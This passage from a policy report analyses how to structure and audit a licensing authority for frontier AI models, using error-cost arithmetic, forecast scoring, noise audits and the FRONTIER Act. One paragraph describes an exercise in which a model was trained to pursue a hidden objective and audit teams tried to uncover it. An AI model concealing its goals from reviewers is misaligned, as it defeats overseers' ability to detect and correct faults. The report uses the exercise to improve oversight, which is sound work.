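The commission would also refuse fewer safe models, and 95% of applications are for safe ones. Suppose a wrongful refusal keeps a model off the market for 180 days, a loss of 18 units. Reducing wrongful refusals from 20% to 5.8% avoids another 0.95 × 0.142 × 18, or 2.4 units, of loss and raises the longest worthwhile delay from 71 days to 95. With a shared reading, the reduction avoids another 1.2 units and raises the longest worthwhile delay from 36 days to 48. A 60-day delay would still not be worthwhile with a shared reading unless a wrongful refusal kept the model off the market for about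 a year.

The share of dangerous models matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 5%, independent members would save only 1.4 units by preventing wrongful approvals, enough to justify 14 added days. Preventing wrongful refusals would save more, about 2.5 units, because nearly all models would be safe. The two savings together would justify up to 40 days.

This calculation counts only the days that the commission adds, so if testing takes 30 days whoever decides, it excludes those days. If a commission voted two weeks after the results arrived, and an administrator would have decided at once, the delay would lose 1.4 units per application. The commission would still have a net benefit of 2.2 units if its members shared a reading half the time, before counting any wrongful refusals it avoided.

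## Checking whether the structure reduces error

It is hard to test an authority's structure by counting its mistakes before and after a change, because the authority rarely learns whether its decisions were right. Refused models stay out of use, and catastrophes are rare. Even a busy authority might decide only 20 major applications a year, which leaves few decisions to compare.

### How long a direct comparison would take

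Suppose a new structure reduces the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 5%, and an auditor somehow knows which decisions were wrong. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the 5% significance level). Under each structure, the auditor then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)²

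decisions, or about 430. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. At 20 decisions a year, the comparison would take about 43 years, half of them under each structure. AI models and the tests for them would change so much in that time that the auditor could not attribute the improvement to the structure.

A bigger improvement takes fewer decisions to detect. If error fell from 20% to 5.8%, as in the earlier comparison of one administrator with five independent commissioners, 84 decisions under each structure would be enough, and collecting them all would take about eight years. But a test of wrongful approvals alone can use only applications for dangerous models. If those are one in 20, the auditor would need 8,600 applications under each structure to get 430 it could use.

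A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the authority licensed 60 models and none caused a catastrophe, the average chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 4.9% per model, at 95% confidence. The authority would have to license 149 models without a catastrophe to show that the chance was below 2%, the break-even chance in the earlier example.

### Scoring members' forecasts

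Members can also forecast events that will either happen or not within a few months. Before each decision, they could write down the chance that outside researchers will defeat the model's main biological safeguard within 90 days, or that the developer will have to report a serious incident within six months. An auditor can then calculate each member's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

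B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the member gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one commissioner gives an 80% chance that researchers will defeat the safeguard and a 20% chance of an incident, while another gives 30% and 5%. Researchers do defeat the safeguard, but there is no incident. The first commissioner scores [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²]/2, or 0.04. The second scores [(0.3 − 1)² + (0.05 − 0)²]/2, or about 0.25. Two forecasts are little evidence of anyone's skill, but five questions on each of 20 applications a year would produce 100 forecasts per member.

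The formula gives members a reason to report the probability they actually believe. A member who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30% and a worse score by reporting any other number.

A Canadian government intelligence unit has shown that this kind of scoring is practical. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of its forecasts from 2005 to 2011, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The average score was 0.074. Using the overall frequency of the forecast events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240.

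The analysts tended to be less confident than their record justified, especially on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the size of the adjustment using the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

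Few agencies keep such records. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are. Mandel and Barnes suggest several reasons, including analysts' reluctance to use numbers and worry about what a scorecard might reveal.

Vague questions are another obstacle. About 20% of the Canadian unit's numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. An AI authority could borrow definitions from legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. But the developer has to report the incident, and if it hides one, the members who predicted no incident will seem more accurate than they were.

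Members could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. An auditor can prevent this by writing the questions and comparing members only with colleagues who answered the same ones.

The Brier score's most serious limitation is that it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a member who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099 and one who says 4% can expect 0.0108. An auditor would need several hundred forecasts to tell the two members apart reliably, yet in the earlier break-even example the difference between 1% and 4% determined whether the application was approved or refused. Good scores on common events are some evidence of sound judgement, but a member who is good at predicting broken safeguards may still be poor at judging catastrophic risk.

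### Giving the same file to two panels

An authority can have two panels judge the same application separately to see how much their judgements differ, without waiting for any outcome. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of exercise a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation in judgements of the same case.

*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit at an insurance company where two underwriters' prices for the same policy typically differed by 55%, and two claims adjusters' payouts by 43%. Prices of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by about 55% of their average. Asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, 828 executives gave a median answer of 10%. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations already have evidence of noise but don't want to look at it, because it makes people look bad.

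Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), did much the same for disability benefits. GAO's *The Social Security Administration Should Provide More Management and Leadership* (1976) reports that ten state agencies judged the same 221 claims and all agreed on only 48 (22%). At least six agencies agreed on whether to approve or deny 119 claims, but they disagreed about the reasons in 95 of them. The claims were not a random sample, and the department responsible had serious reservations about whether the findings were valid. Still, the exercise shows that a legislature can order a noise audit of an agency that has never done one.

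The rate at which two panels disagree gives only a minimum for their error rate. If they reach opposite decisions on 20% of applications, one panel must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because the audit can't detect mistakes that both panels make. Kahneman made this point about underwriters in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), saying that using 12 of them would eliminate the noise but leave the bias.

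A low rate of disagreement between commissions can be a bad sign. Two commissions of five independent members, each with 80% accuracy and voting by majority, would each be wrong 5.8% of the time and would disagree with each other 10.9% of the time. If all ten members shared one reading of the evidence half the time, each commission would be wrong more often (12.9%), but they would disagree only 5.5% of the time. An official could therefore make audit results look better by giving both commissions the same staff summary.

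Two panels may also disagree because they apply different standards. Government Executive's *GAO: Social Security disability decisions lack consistency* (2004) describes a study in which judges allowed 64% of disability cases, while the agency's quality reviewers would have allowed only 13%. A gap that large suggests that the two groups disagreed about what the law required, a disagreement that more evidence about each applicant would not have resolved.

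In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested duplicate panels by sending 170 of its 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). It repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) calculates that if the conference had accepted only papers that the committees chose for talks, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

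Licensing could produce a similar pattern if dangerous models are rare. Suppose two panels judge the same 40 applications and each refuses a different two. They agree on 36 applications, or 90%, but on none of the refusals. An auditor should therefore report agreement on refusals separately.

The authority also has to decide beforehand which panel's answer counts. In 2014 NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. If an AI authority used this rule with two independent commissions, wrongful approvals would rise from 5.8% to 11.3%. It would be safer to choose the official panel by lot and treat any disagreement as a reason to order another test before granting the licence. Since qualified experts are scarce, the authority might send only one application in five to two panels, choosing them at random after the file is complete so that staff can't prepare those files more carefully.

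### Cases with known answers

Panels can also judge old cases whose outcomes the auditor already knows. Staff would reconstruct the file as it stood before a model's release, remove the names of the model and its developer, and give it to people who had not worked on the case. Several administrators working alone and several commissions could judge the same 40 files within weeks, much faster than waiting for new applications.

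Blinding is difficult, because an expert may recognise a well-known model from its test results. Choosing the cases is a bigger problem, because only released models have a record of use. If none of them caused a catastrophe, a panel that approved every file would appear to make no wrongful approvals, so the auditor needs some files that a good panel should refuse.

Auditors could create such files by working with a developer to train a model with a hidden fault. In a 2025 exercise of this kind, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. A licensing authority could use similar models to compare structures and to learn how much access its testers need.

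In 2007 GAO staff also tested a real licensing agency with an application it should have refused. They invented a company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy equipment containing radioactive material, and received a genuine licence within 28 days. Nobody had checked whether the company existed, a weakness that adding commissioners would not have fixed.

Auditors couldn't easily invent a frontier AI developer, so panel members would usually know they were taking part in an exercise. They might read the files more carefully than usual, or refuse more often because they expected a trap. Auditors could reduce the extra refusals by including many safe models and not telling members how many files are faulty.

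### Figures from the authority's own files

An auditor can collect the figures in the next table starting with the authority's first decision, provided staff file a provisional decision before they hear any advice.

| Measure | How it can mislead | How people could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of draft decisions that advice changed | A change may be for the worse, and staff may write better drafts because they expect criticism | Staff write weak drafts so that the committee appears useful | Outside reviewers judge a sample of drafts and final decisions without knowing which is which |
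| Share of dissents that events bore out | Nobody can check a dissent against a refusal if the model stays off the market | Members write vague warnings that almost any incident would confirm | Each dissent names an event, a date and a probability |
| Days that each step added | Steps that run in parallel may add none | Staff start the clock late or stop it while they wait for the developer | The auditor counts from the day the application arrives |

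The probability in a dissent matters because a dissenter can judge risks well even if most of the events they warn about never happen. Suppose dissenters file ten objections, each giving a 30% chance that someone will steal the model's weights within a year. If thefts occur in three of the ten cases, the forecasts were accurate, although seven warnings did not come true. Counting only the warnings that came true would make the dissenters look unreliable.

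These figures are different from concordance, the rate at which an agency's decisions match its panel's advice. The FDA's record shows that concordance can be high whether a panel persuades the agency or only predicts its decision.

### Proposals to audit the evaluators

Recent proposals apply some of these methods to the private firms that assess AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US listed companies. To check an audit, a second auditor could repeat it with the same access. The paper also recommends measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and publishing reports on the industry at least quarterly.

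Under Goodhart's law, once a measure becomes a target, people tend to pursue it instead of the outcome it represents. If commissioners needed good Brier scores to be reappointed, for example, they would have a reason to lobby for easier questions. Pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, offers partial protection. The auditor publishes the questions, the measures and the standard for success before seeing any results.

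The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version of these checks. The July text would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but would not require a sample of assessments to be repeated regularly. It would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The text has no matching penalty for an assessor that wrongly finds good safeguards inadequate, so revocations would not reveal that kind of error.

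GAO would have to report every year on the number of assessors, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry, but the bill does not require it to measure how often they are right. Congress would also receive reports twice a year on the Commerce Secretary's use of emergency orders, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Unless those reports also covered referrals that led to no order, Congress could not check cases where the Secretary should have acted but didn't.

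A law creating a licensing authority could give GAO the members' forecasts, the provisional decisions and the complete files, including those on refused applications. The files would also need to be kept long enough for later audits. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and assessors to keep full assessment reports for at least five years, but that minimum is too short if an auditor in 2035 wants a new panel to judge applications from 2028.
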